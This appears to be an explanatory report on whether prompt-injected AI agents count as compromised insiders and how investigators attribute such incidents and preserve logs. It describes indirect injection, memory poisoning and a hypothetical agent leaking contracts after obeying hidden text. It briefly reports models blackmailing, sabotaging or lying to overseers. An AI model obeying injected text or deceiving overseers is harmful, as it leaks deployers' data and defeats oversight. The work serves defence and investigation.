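# Prompt-injected AI agents as compromised insiders: classifying and attributing the incident

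## AI agents, prompt injection and the three classes of insider

An insider is anyone whom an organisation trusts with access to its systems, premises or information. When harm comes through that access, investigators commonly ask whether the insider was careless, meant harm, or was compromised, meaning that an outsider was working through them. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files, code or web browsing, now hold the same kind of access. An outsider can redirect an agent by placing instructions in text that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Whether a redirected agent belongs in the same class as compromised employees matters because the class an investigator chooses determines whom the investigation pursues and what the organisation repairs.

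Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department runs an agent that has its own account, can read the folder of supplier contracts and can send email. A buyer asks it to check a supplier's new price list against the current terms. The agent opens the price list and the contracts folder, writes the buyer a competent summary, and also emails eleven contracts to an address outside the company. The security team learns of this two weeks later and pulls the logs. They accurately show a valid login, a folder the account had permission to read and a mailbox it had permission to use, but the team still has very little idea of what happened.

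### What an agent reads and how it acts

A language model on its own produces text. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), developers create agentic AI by connecting such a model to other software so that it can plan and act without human intervention. Six government bodies in five countries released this guidance together, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: a model at the centre, memory, a means of retrieving documents, and tools, all running in a loop of planning, acting and revising.

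In the purchasing case, the loop would work roughly as follows. The software around the model assembles one long text, the context, and passes it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The software carries out the request with the agent's credentials, adds the result to the context and passes the longer text back, repeating this until the model returns a finished answer. Because the model only produces text, the software is what connects to the mail server, which records only the account used for each action.

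Four kinds of material go into the context. The system prompt holds the standing instructions of the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and gives it access. The user's request here comes from the buyer. Tool output is whatever the tools return, including the full text of the supplier's price list. Stored memory contains notes the agent kept from earlier sessions. These do not carry equal authority. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a scheme of "trust layers" that ranks system instructions highest, the user's instructions second and tool output lowest. Stored memory is hard to rank because a note may derive from any of the other three sources.

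Nothing inside the model dependably enforces such a ranking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and badly built sites ran them. Developers fixed that by writing queries in a way that makes the database engine treat whatever a visitor types as a value and never as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far and receives the deployer's orders and the supplier's prose as the same kind of input. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability, and he proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program that a less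 privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf.

Developers try to mark off untrusted text by wrapping documents in delimiters, labeling each passage by its origin, and training models to give priority to the deployer's text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and labels useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary. Operating systems have such a boundary because they can mark a region of memory as data, which the processor will then refuse to execute. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of the separation between instructions and data in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, and none of the models they tested scored high on it. Newer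 models have since replaced those, and resistance to injection varies a good deal between models, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes most current methods as best-effort heuristics that nobody can provably enforce. A good model or a mailbox filter therefore makes injection less likely, but doesn't allow investigators to rule it out.

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, even perfect separation would likely stop a large share of injections but probably not all of them. In the purchasing case, the supplier's document might contain no command, only the false statement that the manufacturer's own lawyers now receive contract copies at a new address. An agent that treated this statement purely as information could still act on it.

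### Direct injection, indirect injection and memory poisoning

*Prompt injection*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the attack as one that exploits the way an application joins untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. How the untrusted input reaches the application makes a large difference to an investigation.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, summarising NIST's taxonomy, describes it as a user entering text that causes the model to take unintended or unauthorised actions. If the buyer had worded a request to get round the system prompt, the leak would be direct injection, and the chief suspect would be an employee identifiable by their login. Outsiders can inject directly only where the deployer lets them talk to the agent, as with a customer-service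 assistant.

In indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to write something it will later read as part of its work. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview. The instruction can also be hidden in an email, a web page or a calendar entry, and sometimes in a field that few people would think of as a document. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a Check Point executive describes attackers who wrote an instruction into the headers of web requests, which led a log-reading agent to stop recording their traffic.

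In memory poisoning, the injected text enters the agent's stored notes or a document collection it consults, and the agent retrieves it in a later session. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*) that an instruction planted once may take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. He also said that there may be no malware, stolen credentials or compromised account for ordinary controls to find. Researchers, he said, have demonstrated the technique far more than attackers have used it. It still complicates the purchasing case, because the price list the agent read that morning could be harmless and the cause could be a note from the month before.

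### The negligent, the malicious and the compromised insider

The three classes grew up around people, and human examples show them best.

A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness or error. Examples are an employee who discloses internal documents by pasting them into a public chatbot to save time, and one who never installs updates on a company laptop.

A malicious insider causes harm on purpose. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, had authorised access to counterintelligence files and passed their contents to a hostile state.

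A compromised insider is a trusted person or account through which an outsider acts, either with stolen credentials or by deception. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* recounts how an employee of the engineering group Arup transferred $25 million after an attacker impersonated the company's chief financial officer with a deepfake. The employee had real authority but acted on false instructions. When a password is stolen instead, the outsider operates the account and the employee does nothing. Both cases belong to the compromised class as defined here, though published taxonomies disagree about where to put the deceived employee. The purchasing agent looks much more like the Arup employee than like a stolen login.

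The most widely circulated figures on the size of each class among human insiders come from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the security vendor DTEX sponsored. The institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners in 354 organisations and analysed 7,490 incidents. The average annual cost per organisation was $19.5 million, with $10.3 million from negligence, $4.7 million from malicious insiders and $4.5 million from credential theft. Every organisation in the sample had suffered at least one material insider event, so the averages don't represent organisations in general.

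Press reports also give 53, 27 and 20 per cent for negligence, malice and credential theft, but they differ on what the percentages measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* presents them as shares of the money lost, while TechTarget presents them as shares of events. Ponemon Institute's own summary gives them as shares of incidents. They cannot all be shares of cost, because the dollar amounts work out at about 53, 24 and 23 per cent of the total. Negligence accounts for 53 per cent on either measure, which may be how the confusion began. The percentages are approximate, since the study's average counts per organisation (13.8 negligent incidents, 6.3 malicious and 5.3 of credential theft) give about 54, 25 and 21 per cent. Credential theft is the least common of the three and the most expensive per incident, at $842,462 against roughly $745,000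 for each of the others.

These numbers are weak evidence about agents, because the study classed people and their logins, and its fieldwork ended in September 2025. Its narrowest label, credential theft, does not clearly cover the Arup transfer either. However, the sponsor's announcement, DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), uses a broader category, "outsmarted employees", which includes credential theft. An investigator who used 20 per cent as the prior probability that an outsider was behind a misbehaving agent would be applying a figure from a different population.

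### Why agents came to count as insiders

An agent can be called an insider because of its access and its actions. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reduces the US government's definitions to two elements: the insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage. Neither requires intent. The National Insider Threat Task Force's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an organisation can apply it to an agent without first deciding whether software can intend anything. The purchasing agent satisfies both elements. However, Pistillo and colleagues also point out that most existing frameworks say "a person" or "personnel", so an agent can satisfy both elements and still fall outside the programme that applies them.

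The memorandum goes further, and seems to overstate the case, in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that an internally deployed agent combines an insider's broad access with the scale of an outside attack, and that it could overwhelm insider-security methods that depend on human labour. Where a deceived employee makes one bad transfer, an agent that reads every supplier's mail may repeat the mistake each time the injected text recurs.

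Some companies already count AI agents as insiders. DTEX reports that 19 per cent of organisations in the Ponemon study classed AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a later survey of 600 chief information security officers by the vendor Trellix, in which 78 per cent included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. The gap between these figures does not measure growth, because the surveys used different questions and samples, and including agents in an insider-risk programme is a weaker step than treating them as equivalent to staff.

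The Trellix survey also shows how the label can hide the cause of an incident, which an investigator needs to know. Among the 587 companies that reported an incident, careless or accidental actions by employees and trusted users made up 43 per cent of incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same people 29 per cent, and "AI or autonomous systems" 28 per cent. The first two categories explain why an incident happened, but the third only identifies what carried out the action. It could include badly configured agents, agents that an attacker redirected, and agents that went wrong on their own.

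Researchers use "insider threat" in conflicting ways when they write about AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves "agentic insider threat" for an agent with no external adversary, whose training left it with subtly wrong goals. Lazer and colleagues instead discuss insider risk from a "compromised or misdirected" agent that works under valid credentials and whose actions appear legitimate. Separate terms avoid this confusion. A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer or deployer did not intend, with no outsider steering it. A hijacked agent causes harm because of instructions an outsider injected. If either leaked the same data by email, it would leave the same entries in the mail log.

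### Actor, causal and source attribution

"Who did this?" is therefore three separate questions. Actor attribution identifies which system or person performed the action. Causal attribution explains why they performed it. Source attribution identifies who wrote and placed any instructions that caused it.

The manufacturer's security team can quickly establish that the agent sent the contracts, because the emails left from the agent's own account and the times match its session with the buyer. This would take longer if the agent had been using the buyer's login, because the team would have to separate what the buyer did from what the agent did under the same name. Shared logins of this kind are common. Help Net Security describes agents that act for a person with that person's permissions.

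The team does not know why the agent sent the contracts. The price list or a note in the agent's memory may have carried an instruction to forward them. Someone in the purchasing department may have written a line into the system prompt years ago, telling the agent to copy contracts to an outside law firm whose address has since passed to a stranger. That would be human negligence rather than an attack. The agent may also have misread the request, or it may be misaligned. If the team opens the price list and finds a sentence in white type asking for copies of all current contracts, the price list becomes a much more likely cause, though the agent may still have ignored the sentence and sent the files for some other reason.

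Even if the team proved that the sentence caused the emails, it still would not know who put the sentence there. The supplier, whose name is on the document, may have written it, or an intruder in the supplier's mailbox may have added it before the price list went out. The address that received the contracts is a lead, but it may belong to a middleman. An employee of the manufacturer could also have edited the file after it arrived. In that case, there is no outsider, the agent does not meet the definition of a hijacked agent, and the team has a malicious insider to find.

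## Deciding whether a hijacked agent counts as a compromised insider

Even if the manufacturer's team establishes that an outsider planted the sentence in the price list and that the agent acted on it, the team would still have to justify filing the incident under compromised insiders, because security organisations disagree about what that class contains. Those that have such a class put stolen logins in it. They tend to put an employee who falls for a trick, the closest human parallel to the agent, in a different class.

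### Where published schemes put a deceived employee

*Defining the Insider Threat* (Bishop and Gates, 2008) observed that government organisations, universities and companies had all studied insider threats without producing a consistent definition of an insider, and argued that this hindered research on detection. There is still no standard vocabulary. *Categories of Insider Threats*, by a subcommittee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US trade association, reviewed more than 35 types of threat and found that organisations typically develop their own terms.

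INSA proposes five common categories of insider threat. Four describe the harm: sabotage, theft of intellectual property or defence information, fraud, and workplace violence. The fifth, unintentional insider threat, covers anyone who causes harm without malicious intent, and its examples include phishing scams.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, in the version online in September 2025, sorts insider threats by intent instead. Unintentional threats come either from negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, or from accidents. CISA lists opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident, along with mistyping an email address. It also describes collusive threats, in which an insider works with an outsider, and third-party threats from contractors and vendors. CISA treats collusion as malicious, so that category doesn't cover an employee who didn't know whom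 she was helping.

IBM's *What are insider threats?* includes compromised insiders, but limits the category to users whose credentials an outsider has stolen. It treats an employee who falls for a phishing attack as negligent. How the Arup employee, who sent $25 million to an impersonator, and an ordinary stolen password are classified would therefore depend on the scheme.

| Scheme | Employee whom an outsider deceives | Login that an outsider steals |
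|---|---|---|
| CISA | Unintentional (accidental) | No class of its own |
| INSA | Unintentional | No class of its own |
| IBM | Negligent | Compromised |
| Ponemon Institute | Not clearly covered | Credential theft |

One attack can also involve two classes of insider. IBM notes that compromised insiders often result from negligence, and cites the trading platform Robinhood as an example. In 2021 a scammer obtained credentials for its customer-support systems by phone, then stole more than 5 million customer email addresses and 2 million names. By IBM's definitions, whoever took the call was negligent, and the account was compromised. In the Arup case the attacker never needed a login, so the incident would be recorded only as negligence.

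CISA groups an employee who mistypes an address with one who opens a phishing attachment, which seems unhelpful for an investigation. Only the phishing case involves an attacker, and a team that files both as accidents has little reason to look for one. The grouping makes more sense for prevention, since training can reduce both kinds of mistake. DTEX's newer label for the Ponemon categories, "outsmarted employees", suits investigations better because it implies that someone deceived the employee.

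Practitioners who use the three classes also often treat compromised credentials as the test for a compromised insider. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates*, Alger (2026) quotes executives from five security vendors. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust defines compromised insiders as those whose credentials or devices an attacker has compromised. Aviv Nahum of Above Security lists insiders who are malicious, careless, compromised, coerced or "completely unaware that they are helping an attacker". This report includes deceived employees in the compromised class, though other schemes do not, so that an investigator can tell from the class whether an outsider was working through the insider.

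### The impostor and the deceived insider

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), which dealt with the traces that misuse leaves in a computer's audit records, drew a related distinction. Its discussion of *Internal Penetration* separates the masquerader, who operates under another user's identity, from the legitimate user who is himself the threat. A masquerader's activity comes on top of the real user's normal work under the same user number. Anderson reasoned that this extra use should be detectable from unusual times of use and abnormal frequency, volumes of data, and patterns of access to programs or files.

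*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, later treated masqueraders and traitors as two distinct cases of insider attack. Permission checks are little help against a masquerader. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* assumes that he doesn't try to gain further privileges and opens whatever his victim can open, so its method looks for behaviour that doesn't match the victim's.

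The Arup employee fits neither description, because nobody else was using the account and the employee was not disloyal. The compromised class therefore needs to be split into impostors and deceived insiders. An impostor is an outsider who uses stolen credentials to operate a trusted account. A deceived insider is a trusted person whom an outsider has misled into performing the harmful action themselves.

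Impostors and deceived insiders require different investigations from the first day. With an impostor, the team has to work out when the intruder got in and which sessions were theirs, and can lock them out by resetting the credentials. A reset doesn't help when an insider was deceived, because every session is genuine, and the team has to find the message that misled the person.

A hijacked agent resembles the deceived insider. In the purchasing case, only the agent used its account, and it sent the emails during a task the buyer had requested. The outsider never had the password, could not browse the contracts folder, and saw only what the agent sent him. If the team changed the agent's credentials, the agent would log in with the new ones and might read the same price list again. Anderson's signs would still help somewhat, because eleven contracts is a lot of material for a task that concerned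 one supplier, but the hour and the login would look normal.

An incident can also begin with deception and continue with impersonation. If the injected text led the agent to send out its own access key, the outsider could then use the key to log in, much as the Robinhood attacker did after his phone call. The team would have to deal with both the exposed key and the text that led the agent to disclose it.

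### Where the likeness to a deceived employee fails

Investigators can ask a deceived employee what she believed to help distinguish her from an accomplice, but they have no comparable question to ask an AI agent. In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a former head of the UK government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, consider how intent might apply to a language model. They suggest that it would mean equating the model's intent with its design features or its instructions, although they allow that intent might also emerge from neither.

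Taken literally, this would turn the outsider's sentence into the agent's own intent, because the sentence is one of the instructions in the context. A hijacked agent would then be a malicious insider. Martin and Mercer's earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, comes close to this view when it lists AIs subverted by hostile states or criminals as an example of AIs causing harm intentionally. For classification this looks like a mistake, because the intention belongs to whoever wrote the sentence. Their longer paper offers a better tool because it treats external influence and intentionality as separate dimensions, so an investigator can record strong external influence and leave the agent's intent open.

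Even the word "deceived" fits an agent only loosely. The Arup employee believed that the chief financial officer was giving the order. An agent may follow a line of white text in a price list simply because it is in the context, even if the line doesn't claim to come from anyone. "Deceived insider" therefore describes the agent's role in the incident and doesn't imply that it held a false belief.

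The employee also remembers what happened. She can describe the voice, say what reassured her, and perhaps recognise the trick next time. Once an agent's session closes, only the notes that the software has saved carry over. Investigators can show the log to a new session and ask why the contracts went out, but the reply will be newly written text from a model that has no memory of the event. Martin and Mercer warn that even the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out comes from statistical prediction and is not a literal account of how the model reached its conclusion. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable too, so an interview with the employee is better evidence, but still imperfect. In memory poisoning, the agent keeps the outsider's instruction but has no record that it was a trick.

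The largest practical difference is that an agent has copies. A phishing email sent to fifty employees may fool three of them. Fifty copies of one agent share a model and often a system prompt, so text that works on one may work on all of them, including copies at other companies that received the same price list. Not every copy will necessarily fail, because model output varies between runs and each copy has different material in its context. Still, the team cannot blame the incident on one agent's lapse, and replacing the agent with a fresh copy would not remove the weakness. Training may contribute to the problem. Martin and Mercer cite research in which models tuned to follow instructions tended to be more vulnerable to manipulation.

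### A membership test

A usable rule has to avoid questions about the agent's loyalty or beliefs, which nobody can answer. A harmful action by an agent belongs in the compromised class, as a case of a deceived insider, if four things are true:

1. The agent acted through access that the deployer had given it.
2. The agent had read an instruction that an outsider wrote without any authority to give it.
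3. That instruction caused the action.
4. The action served the writer's aim.

An agent counts as an insider only if it has authorised access. A public chatbot with no internal access isn't one, even if visitors get it to write embarrassing things. This requirement also separates a hijacked agent from a stolen agent account. If an outsider copies the agent's key and reads the contracts folder himself, he is an impostor and the agent did nothing. The deployer need not have approved every step the agent takes. Martin and Mercer point out that human insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them. Likewise, an agent that starts with legitimate access and then follows injected text into other systems still qualifies as an insider.

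Authority depends on who wrote the instruction and what they were entitled to ask for. In the purchasing case, an old line in the system prompt about copying contracts to a law firm would fail the test, because somebody in the department was entitled to write it. A supplier is entitled to state its prices in a document the agent reads, but not to direct the manufacturer's agent. A false statement planted to produce the same result, such as a new address for the manufacturer's lawyers, should count as an instruction here even though it contains no command.

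The writer of the injected text must also be an outsider, since an employee who planted it would be a malicious insider using the agent as a tool. The team may not know who wrote the text until late in the investigation, so the classification should stay provisional until the team has ruled out everyone on its own staff.

The team needs to test separately for causation before relying on this condition, because an instruction can be in the context without having caused anything.

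The writer's aim matters because agents can follow text that nobody meant them to follow. Suppose an agent reads a security newsletter that quotes a sample injection, and carries out the injected instructions. An unauthorised outsider wrote the text and it caused the action, but the newsletter's author only wanted to inform readers. This is an accident, and calling it a compromise would send the team after an attacker who does not exist. The text itself is usually the best evidence of the writer's aim. An instruction to send all current contracts to an outside address, written in the same colour as the page, is very unlikely to be innocent.

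Botched attacks are harder to classify. An outsider might ask for copies of the contracts and the agent might delete them instead, which helps no one. An employee who tries to wire money to a fraudster but mistypes the account number is still working for the fraudster, and the same reasoning should apply to the agent. The condition is best read as covering any action that attempted what the outsider wanted, even if it failed.

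All four conditions concern the agent's conduct. They leave open whether the manufacturer was careless in letting an agent that reads suppliers' documents also send contracts outside the company. Finding that an outsider compromised the agent would not excuse such carelessness. One incident can involve both, as IBM's remark that negligence often leads to compromise implies, and the incident record should have a separate entry for each.

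### The dispute over the insider label

Some authors would object to the exercise from the start, because they use the word "insider" differently or doubt that it helps.

Martin and Mercer are the most willing to extend the term "insider" to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and propose replacing "person" with "entity". They list injected prompts as one way a previously trustworthy AI might become harmful after deployment. They favour the broader definition because personnel security has decades of experience with trusted people who cause harm, and they think AI specialists are mostly ignoring it. They divide personnel security methods into those used before an organisation grants trust, such as vetting, and those used afterwards, such as monitoring.

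The second group applies much better to hijacked agents. Vetting checks for something already present in the candidate, but an agent that passed every test may later read a hostile document. Talk of betrayal is also misleading, because neither the Arup employee nor the agent turned against anyone. The paper describes the evidence base for insider risk as "flimsy" for both humans and AI systems, so the experience it proposes borrowing is less solid than its age might suggest.

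Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with misaligned models. They cite research in which models blackmailed people, sabotaged work or lied to their overseers, and they worry that a model could conceal its actions, as some human spies did for decades. They also mention that honest mistakes could cause accidental disclosures, known as spills, but they do not discuss an outsider steering the model. A hijacked agent still meets their definition of an insider, which requires only authorised access and damaging action.

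Some of their remedies suit hijacked agents better than others. They recommend adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests, all of which could also catch a hijacked agent. They also want rules for disqualifying a model from access, which is sensible when the model has aims of its own. After a hijacking, however, disqualification may remove the agent but leave the poisoned document in the folder, where the replacement agent can read it.

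*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts threats by the part of the system they exploit and by how long they take to appear, so that designers can see where a defence belongs. This places hijacking far from misalignment, because an injection has a payload, text that somebody wrote and a filter might find, while emergent misalignment may have no discrete payload and may never produce an identifiable attack event. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) similarly separates endogenous threats, which stem from flaws in the agent, from exogenous threats, which external adversaries initiate.

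Investigators need to distinguish hijacked agents from misaligned ones. It is simpler to use "insider" to describe the access and "hijacked" or "misaligned" to describe the cause than to reserve "insider" for agents with no outside adversary. Anderson was already discussing masqueraders under the heading of internal penetration in 1980, and a team that restricted the label would, to be consistent, also have to take stolen logins out of its insider programme.

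David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre uses a different term, "inherently confusable deputy", which involves no idea of loyalty. It describes the weakness more accurately than any comparison with employees does, and it directs attention to the agent's privileges, which the deployer can reduce. It is less useful for classifying incidents, because every agent built on a language model is confusable, including one that leaked files because of its deployer's own bad instructions. The deputy and insider ideas are compatible. Haber, in Alger's article, lists confused deputies among the insider attack routes that poorly governed AI agents can open.

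The most practical objection is that security controls should ignore why an agent acted. Rex Booth of SailPoint tells Alger that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. Haber recommends that mass downloads and unusual transfers trigger further verification or approval. In the purchasing case, a rule that held any email to an outside address with several contracts attached would have stopped the leak without anyone recognising an attack, whether the cause was an injected sentence, an outdated system prompt or a misaligned model.

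This argument is very strong for prevention, and an organisation that could adopt only one measure should probably choose such a rule over better classification. It helps much less once the contracts have gone. The team then has to decide whether to delete a note from the agent's memory, correct the system prompt, withdraw the model or warn the supplier that someone may have access to its mailbox, each of which addresses a different cause. Nahum makes a related point about people, saying that the right response is sometimes investigation, sometimes coaching and sometimes restricted access. Choosing between them requires some idea of why the insider acted.

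### CISA's revised guide

CISA had an opportunity to settle the question in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency published a revision of its 2020 Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September. The revision adds material on hybrid and remote work, access control, visitor screening, difficult staff departures and AI. CISA described the AI content as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* specifies that the targets are individuals within an organisation.

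Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* describes a broader AI section than CISA's own short description does, with enough specific detail to suggest that the section does cover more. According to the article, insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters, or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems, and outsiders could use AI-written phishing messages or deepfakes against employees. The article says the guide advises organisations to train staff in the use of AI, secure existing tools, classify sensitive data and review the agreements that govern AI systems.

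In both accounts the insider is still a human, and AI is either a tool for deceiving staff or a system that staff might damage or misuse. Despite its headline, SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) states that the guide does not cover the risk from AI systems themselves, including agents and machine identities (the accounts and keys that software uses to log in). The closest example to a hijacked agent in the reported material is a trusted employee poisoning a model's training data. In the purchasing case, by contrast, an outsider reaches the agent through an ordinary business document.

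The manufacturer therefore cannot cite CISA's guide as authority for calling its agent a compromised insider, so it has to write that rule into its own policy. INSA recommends that organisations with their own terms map them onto common ones when they exchange information. If the manufacturer shared the case with a body that uses CISA's older categories, the closest match would be an unintentional, accidental threat. The manufacturer would need to add that an outsider caused the accident and that the insider was not a person.

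## Securing the record of what the agent read and did

Three of the four conditions in the membership test concern an instruction, but the manufacturer's logs contain no instructions. The log entries would look the same whether the agent followed white text in the price list, obeyed an outdated system prompt or misread the buyer's request. The team therefore has to collect the text the agent read, some of which may have disappeared in the two weeks before anyone noticed the leak.

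### What an access log leaves out

Logs designed for AI agents contain more than a mail server's, but many still omit the text itself. According to Microsoft's published list of fields, the audit record for its Copilot assistants identifies the user, the time, the model version and each file or email that Copilot opened, with a yes-or-no field for whether the software detected an injection in that item. The user's prompt and Copilot's reply appear only as message identifiers. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft confirms that the audit log holds a transcript's ID but not its full text, which a separate product attempts to retrieve. A "yes" for the price list would give the team a good place to start, but it would not establish that the agent obeyed what it read. Because detectors miss some injections, a "no" would be only weak evidence that the price list was clean.

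OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens in each request. Recording the messages sent to the model, its replies and the system instructions is opt-in, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. A deployer that keeps the defaults could therefore know how many tokens the agent read but be unable to recover the text.

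In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can recover. If a log notes that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, it covers the action without making it recoverable. They also prove that nobody can decide from a log whether an agent complied with a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log contains. So more entries of the kind the manufacturer already has would not help.

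Huntress's *Codex Red* shows how much can depend on the missing text. The security firm investigated a Linux machine whose user was building two web applications with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An intruder had already installed a cryptocurrency miner. When the user complained of loud fans, Codex suggested slowing the processor, which quietened the fans but left the miner running. Hours later the user installed Huntress's monitoring software, which flagged commands from both the attackers and Codex. One Codex command checked whether a local web service was responding, which an intruder exploring the machine might also do. Codex also chained several operations into one line and suppressed their output, much as attackers do.

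The analysts eventually identified at least two groups of attackers, one of which wiped more than 40 log files. They distinguished Codex's commands from the attackers' by reading its session logs and chat history and matching the timestamps. This work was slow, and Huntress calls knowing what the user had asked for "essential" to it.

Huntress' *AI Agent Security Risks* later presented the case as an example of insider risk from AI agents, although there was no prompt injection and Codex was doing what its user asked. The confusion was about actor attribution, and the user's prompts resolved it. Prompts would help the manufacturer less. It already knows that its agent sent the emails, and its buyer asked only for a price comparison, so its team needs the rest of the agent's context.

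### What to preserve first

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts the established digital forensics rule of collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Its list for AI systems starts with the working memory of the chips that run the model, though the paper describes recovery from it as "largely aspirational". The assembled context comes next, and training data comes last. The checklist below broadly follows this order for evidence that a deployer can usually reach, and adds the agent's permissions.

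| Evidence to preserve | What it helps establish | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full context at the moment of action | Whether the suspect text reached the model | Vanishes with the request unless software logs it |
| 2. Tool calls and results, with all arguments | What the agent did and what each tool returned | Logs expire, or never included the details |
| 3. Retrieved documents, with version and uploader | What the file contained at the time, and who supplied it | People edit, replace or delete files |
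| 4. Memory contents, with the date of each note | Whether the instruction came from an earlier session | The agent adds to and rewrites its notes |
| 5. Model version and settings | Whether later tests use the same system | The provider updates or retires the model |
| 6. Permissions in force | Whether the deployer had given the agent this access | Administrators change them, often in response to the incident |

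How long logs last varies between products. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, so they would outlast the manufacturer's two-week delay. Some agents delete their logs within days. Permissions come last because they usually change slowly, but a team that withdraws the agent's access on the first morning should copy the settings before doing so.

For the context, the team needs a record of what the model received, not of everything the agent could have opened. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record that lists the specific passages that entered the context, and calls this principle "retrieval provenance over availability provenance". In the purchasing case, the agent had access to the whole contracts folder, so a list of available files would barely narrow the search.

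The record should also show which document each of the agent's labels referred to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank, where the agents cited their inputs by labels such as "in-3". Two language models, acting as forensic readers, had to find which earlier records contained a particular value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. Without the table matching labels to records, one reader, Sonnet, still located the value every time. However, in 26 of the 28 cases where the citation could not be settled without the table, it named a cited record anyway. Twenty-two of these answers were correct, but an investigator could not have told them from the four wrong ones using the evidence supplied. With the table, both readers gave more answers that the evidence supported.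 Human examiners may be more willing to say that they don't know, but they would need the same table to support a finding.

Today's copy of the price list is weak evidence of what the agent read two weeks ago, so the team should also retrieve the file's version history and, if possible, the original email attachment. The uploader's name is a starting point for source attribution, but it doesn't establish who wrote the hidden sentence.

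The model version is hard to identify when a provider hosts the model, because the provider may change it without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data behind it. Until providers offer this, the manufacturer can only save the version its provider reported. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that auditors also need the version of the harness, the software that assembles the context.

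*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can record that a passage was in the context, but measuring its influence requires a causal test, such as scoring how much each passage contributed to an output.

### Tracing an action back through an OpenClaw session

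In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined how much of this evidence a real agent leaves behind. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through chat applications and can send email, browse the web and run commands on its owner's computer. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. They also read the source code to find out what the files meant.

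The examination has five phases. Agent characterisation establishes which model, settings and tools the agent had. Knowledge reconstruction recovers its memory and the files that shaped its context. Interaction tracing identifies who communicated with it and what they could see, and action reconstruction produces a timeline of what it did. Attribution then interprets this evidence to link actions to their origins.

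The most useful artefact was the session transcript, which stores user messages, the model's replies, any reasoning the provider returns, and every tool call with its arguments and result. A shared identifier connects each call to its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so it stays on the disk. Dated memory files and old copies of the configuration help investigators estimate what information the agent had and what it was allowed to do on a given day.

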